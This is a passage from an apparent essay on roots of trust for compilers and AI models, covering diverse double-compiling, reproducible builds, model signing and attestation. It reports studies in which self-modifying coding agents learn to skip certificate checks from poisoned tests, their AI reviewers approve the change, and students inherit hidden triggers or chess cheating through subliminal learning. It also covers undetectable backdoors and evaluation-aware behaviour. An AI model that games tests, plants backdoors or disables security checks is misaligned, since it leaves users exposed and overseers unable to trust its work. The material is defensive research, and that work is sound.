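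| Executable | Translated by | Style of its own instructions | Style it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Rowan | Rowan's | Willow's |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 | Willow's | Willow's |
| Honest Willow | Earlier honest Willow | Willow's | Willow's |
| Corrupted Willow | Earlier corrupted Willow | Willow's plus hidden rules | Willow's plus hidden rules |

All four come from the same source. Stage 2 matches an honest Willow but not a corrupted one, because no corrupted copy of Willow was used to build it.

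### What a match and a mismatch prove

Wheeler had an automatic theorem prover work out the proof and a separate program check it. The main result is that if stage 2 and the suspect are identical, the suspect corresponds to its source. This holds under three conditions:

- The independent compiler translates the parent's source accurately.
- The parent's source describes a compiler that translates the suspect's source accurately.
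- Nobody tampers with the files, the machines used for the test or the comparison.

A compiler that has not been tampered with will pass if it is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. The tester must also have the source and build instructions that the makers used. A mismatch therefore shows only that the compiler was tampered with or that at least one of these conditions failed, so the cause may be innocent.

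Wheeler first tested tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as the independent compiler. The files did not match, for two innocent reasons. A known bug made tcc produce slightly longer instructions than necessary, and tcc stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so those two held whatever happened to be in memory. Once he had worked around both problems, the files were identical.

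He then tested two Lisp compilers that Wolfgang Goerigk had written, one clean and one containing a Thompson-style attack. Stage 2 matched the clean compiler and differed from the corrupted one. The differences included code that looked for a login program, which no clean compiler would need.

In the largest test, Wheeler checked the C compiler in GCC 3.0.4 with a commercial compiler from Intel. The executable contained the name of the directory where he built it, so both builds had to use the same directory name. GCC's build instructions also failed to recompile one library at a later stage, which left a mixture of two compilers' output in the finished program. Finding this problem took a long search. After he corrected the instructions, the results matched bit for bit.

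These experiments are good evidence that DDC works on a compiler of industrial size and can catch a planted attack. They give little evidence about whether the compilers in public use at the time were clean, because Wheeler built the tested copies of tcc and GCC himself. An earlier attempt to check the GCC that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, failed because Fedora had not recorded enough detail to repeat its build.

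### Why the second compiler may have flaws

Wheeler calls the second compiler "trusted", meaning that there is good reason to believe nothing in it will distort this test. It can be slow, fail on most programs or even insert malicious code into some of them, as long as it translates the parent's source accurately. If a bug affects the test, the files will probably differ and the tester will investigate.

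A corrupted suspect passes only if the second compiler causes stage 2 to contain exactly the same hidden rules. The attacker would have to arrange this in advance, usually without knowing which compiler the tester will choose. The tester can use a compiler that its owner has kept secret, or an old one from archived disks that predates the suspect, and can repeat the test with several compilers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suspect has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted, and that if it is, there is a 1 in 50 chance that the attacker has also corrupted the second compiler. The chance that the suspect is corrupted and still passes is then 1 in 50,000. Repeating the test with a third compiler would lower it to 1 in 2.5 million if the attacker's chance with that compiler were a separate 1 in 50. But an attacker who could corrupt two compilers may well be able to corrupt a third.

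Independence can also fail by accident. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986, programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Wheeler replies that a self-reproducing backdoor requires clever programming and would not appear in two compilers by coincidence. This is convincing about accidents, but for deliberate attacks the compilers' origins matter more, as they would if independent AI models served as second builders. Intel and the GCC project were separate organisations, and GCC's licence gave Intel a strong reason not to copy its code. An older version of the suspect compiler is a weaker choice for the second compiler because both versions may descend from the same corrupted ancestor.

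A tester has to examine the parent's source as carefully as the second compiler. Suppose an attacker puts the hidden rules into the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes them from the source of version 3. The makers then use version 2 to build version 3. A tester who checks version 3 compiles the source of version 2 as its parent, so stage 1 contains the hidden rules and inserts them into stage 2. Stage 2 matches the makers' version 3 binary, although both are corrupted. A project that wants to rule out this trick has to examine every change between versions.

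### Reproducible builds

DDC needs deterministic compilers, and ordinary software also benefits from reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets an identical executable. Several parties can then rebuild a program and compare hashes to agree on whether someone has compromised the build (Reproducible Builds, 2026), so the relying party does not have to rely on the publisher's build machine alone.

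Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds as a reason to care about reproducible builds. In 2020 intruders changed the company's product while its build system was compiling it, so its programmers saw nothing wrong in the source. An independent rebuild would have produced a different hash, but it would have required access to the company's unpublished source.

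Builds often differ for trivial reasons. A compiler may write the date, a directory name or a random value into the executable, or process files in whatever order the system lists them. In Cox's simulation, two generations of the altered compiler differed at first only because each contained the name of its source file.

Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. OSnews' *Debian embraces reproducible builds* quotes the release team as saying that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce from entering "testing", the collection that becomes the next release. It also blocks an update if the package was reproducible before and no longer is. The Russian news site OpenNET's *В Debian утверждена обязательная поддержка воспроизводимых сборок пакетов* gives these figures:

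| Collection | Source packages | Reproducible on ARM64 processors | Reproducible on x86-64 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 | 36,427 | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Testing, May 2026 | 37,809 | 94.5% | 75.7% |

The 75.7% figure is low mainly because 7,952 packages (21%) had general problems with compiling. Only 1,141 (3%) failed the reproducibility test itself. Excluding the packages with general problems, about 96% were reproducible. The rate was higher still for packages that contain no processor-specific code. *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reports that 23,371 of these passed and 414 failed, a success rate of about 98.3%.

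A reproducible package protects users only once someone has reproduced it. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a public service, reproduce.debian.net, that tries to rebuild official packages. A newer demonstration shows how to set up a Debian computer to install only reproducible packages. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, is further behind. Cannon wrote in August 2026 that it still had no defined way to perform reproducible builds, though he thought one could work without extra effort from the people who upload packages.

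Agreement among many rebuilders doesn't rule out Thompson's attack. If they all use the same corrupted compiler, they all get the same corrupted executable, and their hashes match. With reproducible builds, users don't have to rely on a single build machine, but someone still has to check the compiler, for example with diverse double-compiling (DDC).

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another approach is to rebuild the compiler from something small enough to check by hand. The Go programming language does part of this. Its compiler is now written in Go, but each version can be built with an earlier release. According to Cox, who worked on Go, anyone can start with Go 1.4, which is written in C, use it to compile Go 1.5, and continue to the current version. This rules out a backdoor that exists only in the Go compiler's executable, but not one in the C compiler that builds Go 1.4.

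The stage0 project goes back much further. Its starting point, or seed, is a tiny program called hex0, which converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and ignores comments. For example, it converts the text "48" into a byte with the value 4 × 16 + 8 = 72. In 2023 GNU Guix, a Linux distribution whose packages can all be built from source, adopted a 357-byte version of this seed. The rest of the system follows in stages:

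1. A person checks the 357 bytes against the processor's manual.
2. The seed builds slightly more capable converters, which let a programmer refer to a place in a program by name instead of counting the bytes to it.
3. These build an assembler, which accepts readable names for the processor's instructions.
4. The assembler builds a compiler for a small part of C, which leads to Mes, a program that includes a fuller C compiler.
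5. Mes builds a modified version of tcc.
6. This tcc builds an old version of GCC, which builds newer versions, and these build everything else.

At five bytes a minute, a person could check the seed in about 71 minutes. The main file of the GCC compiler that Wheeler tested has 6,247,750 bytes and would take almost 21,000 hours, which is more than 11 working years.

The user relies on more than the seed. Someone has to read the source for every later stage, including old versions of GCC that few people now know well. When Guix made the change, it still used a prebuilt Guile interpreter to run the build steps, and the whole process ran on an existing Linux kernel. A corrupted kernel could alter the files as the build wrote them. A compiler built from a small seed is still a good choice for the independent compiler in DDC, because its ancestry is unusually well documented.

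### The processor, the source and its authors

These checks all run on a processor. Thompson warned that a malicious change in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect". Wheeler points out that microcode is software, so DDC can cover it if the manufacturer provides the source. Checking the circuits is harder. The tester would have to establish that two chips are equal, perhaps with an electron microscope, and would need the exact layout, which manufacturers may keep secret even from the chip's designers. The result would apply only to the chip examined. An easier precaution is to repeat the test on processors of different makes and ages, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in compatible ways.

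DDC and reproducible builds also can't detect a backdoor in the source code, because the executable will contain the same backdoor and pass every comparison. Reviewers can miss a backdoor even when they read the code, and programmers have held contests to write malicious code that looks innocent.

Users therefore still have to trust the people who write and release the source. NYU lists a March 2024 attack on xz, a compression tool found in most Linux distributions. A contributor spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust, became a maintainer too, and hid a backdoor in the project's test files, along with a build script that appeared only in the official release package. A reproducible build from that package would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. A Microsoft engineer discovered it because logging in to one of his machines took about half a second longer than usual.

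## Signing and attesting an AI model

Diverse double-compiling ties an executable to human-readable source code, but an AI model has no such source. Its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. The easiest claim for a certifier to support is that a file is the one the developer released. It is harder to show that a particular model gave a particular answer, went through a particular test, or came from particular data and code. The hardest claim to support is that the model is safe to rely on. The available tools establish a model's identity and history, while the reliability of any claim about its behaviour depends on the quality of the test used to support it.

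### The file is the one that the developer released

A model usually comes as a folder of files containing the weights, the settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces (tokens) for the model to process. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing such folders, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signer hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list, so anyone who checks the files against the signed list can detect a change to any of them. The format lets the signer use a company's own CA, a bare key or the public signing service Sigstore as the root of trust.

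With Sigstore, the developer doesn't have to guard a signing key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure:

1. The training system identifies itself to Sigstore's CA with a login token.
2. The CA issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The system signs the model, and a public log records the signature and the certificate.
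4. The developer uploads the model with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.
5. The user checks the signature, the proof and the signer's identity, even after the certificate has expired.

The user relies on Sigstore's CA and on the company that runs the login system. Someone who takes over the developer's account can sign a model in the developer's name, and only people who watch the log would notice.

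Nvidia says it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users who follow Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* instructions download the model, the signature and the certificate from the same catalogue, so an intruder who controlled it could replace all three. The Tor Project has the same problem with its download page and key server. Users who keep an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the change. Many users may never check signatures at all, because enforcing them when a server downloads a model is still a manual task, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

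Many people also run a quantised version of a model, which is a different file from the one the developer signed. Quantisation rounds the weights, typically from 16 bits each to about four, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party usually does this, and the developer's signature does not cover the result. The third party can sign the new file, but its signature would be equally valid on a file it had tampered with. Users therefore need the quantisation to be reproducible, like a software build.

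Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for the information needed to reproduce such files in 198 of the 200 most downloaded collections on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. None recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. In a trial on four collections that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tested from the published information. After working out two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors and five on ARM. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality, so the gap looks fixable.

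Repeating the quantisation does not expose a fault in the original weights. An attacker can design weights that behave well until someone quantises them, and repeating the quantisation correctly then reproduces the harmful file exactly.

### The model gave this answer

A signature on a model file does not show that a remote service runs that file, since the company could be serving a cheaper model under the same name. A secure enclave can provide evidence of which model is running if its software hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in its attestation. The user sends an encrypted prompt, as the hospital did with its records, and receives an answer with a signature that covers the answer, the prompt and the model's hash. The user still has to trust the makers of the processor and the GPU, and physical attacks such as TEE.fail can forge the evidence.

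A model's answer depends on its weights and on the standing instructions that an operator usually adds before the user's text, so the signed record has to cover both. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designed such a record for an agency that uses a model to help score grant applications. It links the application as submitted, the cleaned-up text that the model received, the model, the scoring rules and the output. The text is cleaned because an applicant might hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page. Bicakci writes that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

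This protection no longer slows models much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared models running on the same server with and without it. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed, while those with standard software settings could lose 30–40%. Most of the loss comes from communication, because every instruction to the GPU has to cross an encrypted channel. With protection on, each step of one test program took 2.41 times as long when it sent about 181 instructions separately, but 1.04 times as long when it bundled them into one. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports small losses, from under 7% for a small model to near zero for a larger one.

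A zero-knowledge proof would remove the chip makers from the root of trust. It proves mathematically that a stated computation produced the model's answer, without revealing its weights. Bicakci considers such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights.

### The model went through this test

An auditor wants to keep test questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them, and the developer wants to keep the weights secret. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in an enclave that neither side can look into:

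1. *Load.* The enclave starts from published software, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation containing the public key. The developer and the auditor check it. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data.
2. *Run.* The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops either side's code from interfering with the enclave's own software. The test produces one overall result.
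3. *Sign and publish.* The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result, and publishes it in a public registry.

Later, a user can send prompts to a second enclave that loads weights only if their hash matches the audited model's. This gives the user evidence that the answers come from the audited model.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which have no GPU, and a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. It ran 500 prompts from each of three tests:

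| | Enclave on an ordinary processor | GPU without an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers in a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, and using the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as using that processor. At these rates, auditing 10 million tokens would cost $580 and take about 63 days in the enclave, compared with $12 and 14 hours on the GPU.

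Amazon both designs the enclave and runs the server, so users of the prototype rely on one company for two roles that Intel's and AMD's designs separate. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers. A forger would then have to break every maker's enclave, but breaking any one of them would be enough to leak the secret questions or weights.

Enclaves with GPUs remove most of the slowdown. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an Nvidia GPU. The prompts came from a reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate and had never been shown to any model. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, decrypted the answers and graded them. The enclave could provide evidence of which model answered, but the grades depend on AVERI.

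Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that signs and verifies the attestation. AVERI knew and accepted that the evaluators could not see some of Google's code, and outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds. The trial is good evidence that a developer and an auditor can test a commercial model without handing over their secrets, but weak evidence that the prompts would have been safe from a dishonest Google. Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, not the cost of computing.

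An attested result can be accurate and still mislead if the developer chooses which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one AI company tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best. If each version independently had a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, the probability that at least one of 27 would pass is 1 − 0.9<sup>27</sup>, or about 94%. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave publishes its first attestation before it receives a model. A registry could therefore show that an audit started and never produced a result, but not which model was to be audited.

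The audited file may also differ from the one in use. The prototype tested quantised weights, and its designers would let an enclave certify that these were made from the full model, so that the audit could count for both. Treating the two as equivalent is an approximation, and it fails badly if someone has designed the full model's weights to change their behaviour when quantised.

### The model came from this data and code

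The easiest evidence of a model's origin to produce is a signed record. An OpenSSF signature can cover datasets as well as weights. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a standards body for the origin of digital content, describes a signed credential that holds a dataset's hash. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the dataset since the signing, but not that the developer trained the model on that dataset, or only on that dataset. Sharif has drafted an internet specification for a signed chain from training data to each answer, but a verifier would still have to trust the signer of every link.

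Few models are published with even an unsigned record of their training data. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, which found that training data was disclosed for only 14% of them.

A verifier can go further by repeating part of the training, an approach that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer saves the weights at intervals, along with the order of the data and the random numbers used. The verifier picks some intervals at random, trains from one saved copy to the next and compares the results. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer cheated in 100 of them. Repeating 300 intervals would cost 3% as much as the original training, or $3 million for a hypothetical $100 million run, and would have about a 95% chance of catching the developer. If the developer cheated in only one interval, the chance would fall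 to 3%.

The comparison is difficult because GPUs rarely repeat a large calculation bit for bit. Computers round after each operation, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again also gives 100.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the small numbers add up to 0.8 first, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

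A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of small calculations. The order in which it combines them can affect how the total is rounded, and that order can depend on timing, the type of GPU, the software version and how many GPUs share the work. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so tiny differences can grow. A developer can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but the verifier then normally needs the same hardware and software to reproduce the result. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got identical results on three types of GPU by calculating with extra precision and recording how borderline numbers were rounded. Their largest model had 117 million weights, far fewer than commercial models have.

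The verifier could instead accept small differences, but a cheat could hide changes among them. In Liu and Tsai's experiments on quantisation, scattered changes to up to 0.2% of the weights could pass as innocent variation, and their statistical test missed a targeted change.

An enclave can record the data and code used in training as it happens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests using one to show that a developer did not train on a prohibited dataset or exceed a limit on computing power, but notes that GPU enclaves could not yet work across several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid have since trained models on eight protected GPUs in one server, with a 10–13% loss of speed. They did not measure connections between servers, which the largest training runs rely on because they need thousands of GPUs.

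Zero-knowledge proofs of training take much more computation. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

None of these methods shows whether the data was good. Someone still has to examine it, but text written by another model can pass on traits that no reader would notice.

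### What developers and cloud companies offered in 2026

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026. Google and Amazon rented out enclaves, but their own model services did not offer attested answers. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such service, although Bicakci notes that Anthropic had published a design for one. Bicakci also describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an Intel enclave and publishes the approved versions of the model and its instructions.

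| Claim | On offer in 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The file is the released one | Signed models in Nvidia's catalogue; free signing tools | Routine checks when servers download models |
| The model gave this answer | Microsoft's service; Apple's Private Cloud Compute; enclaves for rent | Attested answers from the main services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon |
| The model went through this test | Evaluation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI; Google's trial with AVERI | Signed results from those evaluation services |
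| The model came from this data and code | Signature formats that can cover datasets | Signatures that tie each answer to a model version and its training data |

Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. This lets their systems detect changes when a customer sends the reasoning back, but it doesn't let outsiders check the whole answer. Ansari attributes the lack of attested answers to companies' product decisions, not to missing technology. Asad and Grunseid measured small slowdowns, which supports this view for models that fit on one server.

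### The model is safe to rely on

No signature or attestation can establish that a model is safe, because safety depends on what the model does with inputs that nobody has tried. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token prompts, so tests can cover only a sample. A reviewer can sometimes read the source code of ordinary software and reason about every input, but nobody can yet do this with the weights of a large model.

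*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the same point about agents, which are models that use tools and take actions. A credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what the agent will do. The same weights can give different answers to the same input, and the agent's instructions and tools can change while its weights don't.

Consider an invented company, Larkfield, that sells a model called Heron to answer hospital staff's questions about drug doses. Heron has four certificates:

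| Certificate | What it states | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Larkfield signed the weights with hash 7c41 | Sigstore's CA and Larkfield's login system |
| Answers | The hospital's answers come from weights 7c41 | The makers of the processor and GPU |
| Test | Weights 7c41 answered 2,000 dosing questions with no dangerous error | The same makers, and the auditor who wrote and graded the questions |
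| Training | Weights 7c41 came from the listed data and code | Larkfield's records, and a verifier who repeated 3% of the training |

All four statements are true, but none of the 2,000 questions was about newborns. Their doses are often in micrograms, and Heron gives one in five of them in milligrams instead. Hospitals ask Heron 10,000 questions a day, of which 200 are about newborns, so it gives 40 dangerous answers a day.

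If a model passes a 2,000-question test with no failures, an auditor can normally conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.15% of its answers are dangerous. Heron's actual rate is 0.4%. The calculation is correct, but it applies only to questions like those in the test. Had the auditor drawn 2,000 questions at random from real use, about 40 would have concerned newborns, and the chance of missing the fault would have been about 0.03%. The auditor needed a better test, because stronger signatures on the old one would not have revealed the fault.

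Random sampling also doesn't help against an attacker who searches for inputs on which the model fails, or with a model that behaves differently during evaluations.

A defender of these tools can reply that testing is worth little without trustworthy records. If users can't tell which model they are using, Larkfield could have a careful model tested and then serve a cheaper one. Records also let two auditors confirm they tested the same weights, so they can compare and combine their results. When a nurse reports a wrong dose, the hospital can rule out a substituted model, and Larkfield can identify every other customer running weights 7c41.

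This reply is right about what happens without records, and it is a good reason to build these tools. But it only shows that judging behaviour requires records, and records can't replace a good test. If two models are compared on a test that leaves out newborns, the comparison doesn't cover newborns either. The evidence also applies only to one exact set of weights. When Larkfield retrains Heron to correct the fault, the new weights have a new hash, and nobody has tested them.

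People may also read more into a certificate than it states. Trask and colleagues hope that AI evaluation will one day have an equivalent of the browser's padlock. Many people took the padlock to mean that a website was honest, which a domain certificate does not show. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants knew what the padlock meant, and Chrome replaced the icon in 2023. A certificate for Heron should therefore state, next to the result, that the test had 2,000 questions and that none were about newborns.

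## What could serve as the root when AI systems build AI systems

A certificate for a model covers one exact set of weights, so the developer needs a new certificate for each version. Much of the work on a new version is now done by the previous one. The result is AI-built AI, meaning that other AI systems did most of the work on a system's code, training or testing.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared code base in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February.

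Both figures come from Anthropic. The share of merged code measures volume, but ten lines that determine how training rewards a model can matter more than ten thousand lines of routine tests. Humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads". Anthropic also used its own models to help rate how much Claude led, so the rating is not fully independent. Roesner and Kohno (2026) note in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, writes much of its own later versions, but that people review the result.

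Reviewing each result separately can miss what they have in common. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who approves one AI agent's design and never rereads it. The developer then relies on that design again with every later agent that builds on it. How much this matters depends on whether the builder can pass on a flaw to what it builds.

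### Contamination that outlasted clean rounds

Roesner and Kohno asked whether someone who controls only the tests can corrupt a coding agent that rewrites itself. A coding agent is a language model plus a program that gives the model instructions and tools. The agents in this study keep the same model and change the program around it:

1. The agent solves a set of programming tasks, and automatic tests score the solutions.
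2. The agent reads the record of its work and proposes a change to its own instructions or tools.
3. It makes the change, which produces a new version.
4. The new version starts again at step 1. High-scoring versions are the most likely to have successors.

Roesner and Kohno studied a flaw in which code opens a secure web connection without checking the server's certificate, which makes CAs and root stores useless for that connection. They ran the agents on poisoned tasks, in which only the insecure code passed, and on clean ones. They then gave each resulting agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each, that neither required nor mentioned skipping the check.

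Of 11 runs with poisoned tasks, seven produced an agent that left out the certificate check in all 30 solutions. The other four, and all eight runs with clean tasks, produced agents that always included it. When the connection was only a small part of a larger job, the agents that had left out the check still did so in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions.

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent of each kind and let it continue to modify itself with other tests. The table shows how many of 30 solutions lacked the certificate check afterwards:

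| Tests in the later rounds | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tests | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean tests | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests, plus one on certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests designed to remove this particular flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tests had almost no effect because they did not penalise the flaw. An ordinary website has a valid certificate, so code that skips the certificate check works just as well as code that performs it. Only tests written by someone who already knew about the flaw reduced it much, and they completely removed the harmful instruction in just one of the three agents.

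Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced safe code in the Darwin Gödel Machine and unsafe code in the other two agents, so a certificate for the model alone would not have predicted how each agent behaved.

This is good evidence that contamination can happen and last, but weak evidence about how often it would happen in commercial systems. The study had few runs. The researchers had to alter the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions before the attack worked, because the original instructions discouraged task-specific changes. Several other flaws did not take hold. One that did, skipping the signature check on incoming data, appeared in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the agent.

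The contamination was also much easier to see than Thompson's backdoor, which left no trace in the compiler's source. The harmful instruction or tool was readable text inside the agent, and Roesner and Kohno say that ordinary code analysis would have found the flaw easily. But in two of the runs, all three AI reviewers on the Self-Improving Coding Agent's own committee endorsed turning off the check. When the researchers added an AI security reviewer, it approved the change in the first round because the tests required it, and objected only in the second.

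Checks from outside the model doing the work seem to help. Roesner and Kohno cite experiments in which even limited supervision by simulated humans substantially reduced the loss of safety during self-modification.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An AI builder can also influence its successor by writing its training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The numbers did not mention owls, so nobody reading them would have found anything to remove.

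An invented toy model shows how this can happen. It has two weights, p and q, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is p, and its answer to a number question is 3p + q.

1. The teacher learns to like owls, so its p becomes 1. Its answer to the number question changes from 0 to 3.
2. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to answer 3. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer, so p changes three times as much as q.
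3. The student ends at p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, since 3 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 3. It now likes owls almost as much as the teacher does.

Now suppose the student comes from a different base model, in which the answer is p + 3q. The same training takes the student to p = 0.3 and q = 0.9. It gives the same answer, but its liking for owls has grown by only a third as much. Real models have billions of weights, but the transfer of traits depends on a shared starting point in a similar way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which a model's representation of a trait is partly specific to that model, so the trait passes less reliably to others.

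Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later work found some such transfer, though usually much weaker than between models that share a base. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with a million number sequences written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. After training on the sequences, a student from the same base model named cats in 57–80% of its answers about a favourite animal. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

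Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the shared properties separately. For each kind of pair, they counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student (small Pythia models, except the last row) | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
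| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

These students learned from numbers, but Tang and colleagues also trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a common way to make a small model imitate a large one. With this method, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In their tests of different starting weights and training data, students from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage in picking up the preference. Using a different base model therefore gives some protection when the builder supplies only text, but much less when it supplies its probabilities.

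*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits more worrying than a liking for animals, using teachers and students from the same base model. In one experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for no others, so they had learned a hidden trigger that never appeared in their data. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess task. Its students cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

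The students never fully matched their teachers, and both main results used the teacher's probabilities. With text alone, the French trigger needed 50 times as much data and reached at most 17%. Dubiński and colleagues do not claim that such transfer matters in commercial training. But the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, which may often be the case when a developer's model writes data for its successor.

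A backdoor can also enter a model through the tools used to run it on a machine. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* reports that a machine-learning compiler, which prepares a finished model to run on particular hardware, can add one.

### When no efficient test can find the backdoor

Contamination matters more because even a careful examination of the finished model can miss it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no examination can always find contamination. They studied classifiers, which choose between two answers, such as approving or refusing a loan.

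In their definition, an honest trainer produces a classifier h. A dishonest trainer produces a classifier h′ and a secret key. With the key, its holder can take any input and change it slightly so that h′ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test D that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

| Pr[D says "backdoor" for h′] − Pr[D says "backdoor" for h] |

is negligible. An examiner then does no better than by guessing. They proved two main results, which differ in what the examiner may see:

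| | Answers only | Everything |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner sees | The model's answers to any questions | The weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds with randomly chosen features: random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about patterns hidden in random data, are hard to solve |

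In the first case, nobody without the key can find any input on which the altered model and the original differ. In the second, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed training method and data but tampers with the random numbers only.

The second result is stronger but covers far fewer models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the result requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, which does not describe a trained language model. A later extension to any neural network depends on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. So nobody has shown that a developer could hide such a backdoor in a current language model from an examiner who has the weights. But a certifier who can only ask a model questions can't rule out such a backdoor in any model, however many questions the budget allows.

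The 2022 paper suggested ways to reduce the risk without finding the backdoor. If the trainer can cheat only through the random numbers, the customer can supply them, or several organisations can generate them together so that one honest participant is enough. The trainer must then prove that it used those numbers in the agreed procedure. This works when the customer specifies the training method and only rents computing power. It doesn't help if the builder also chooses the method, which is usual when an AI system does research.

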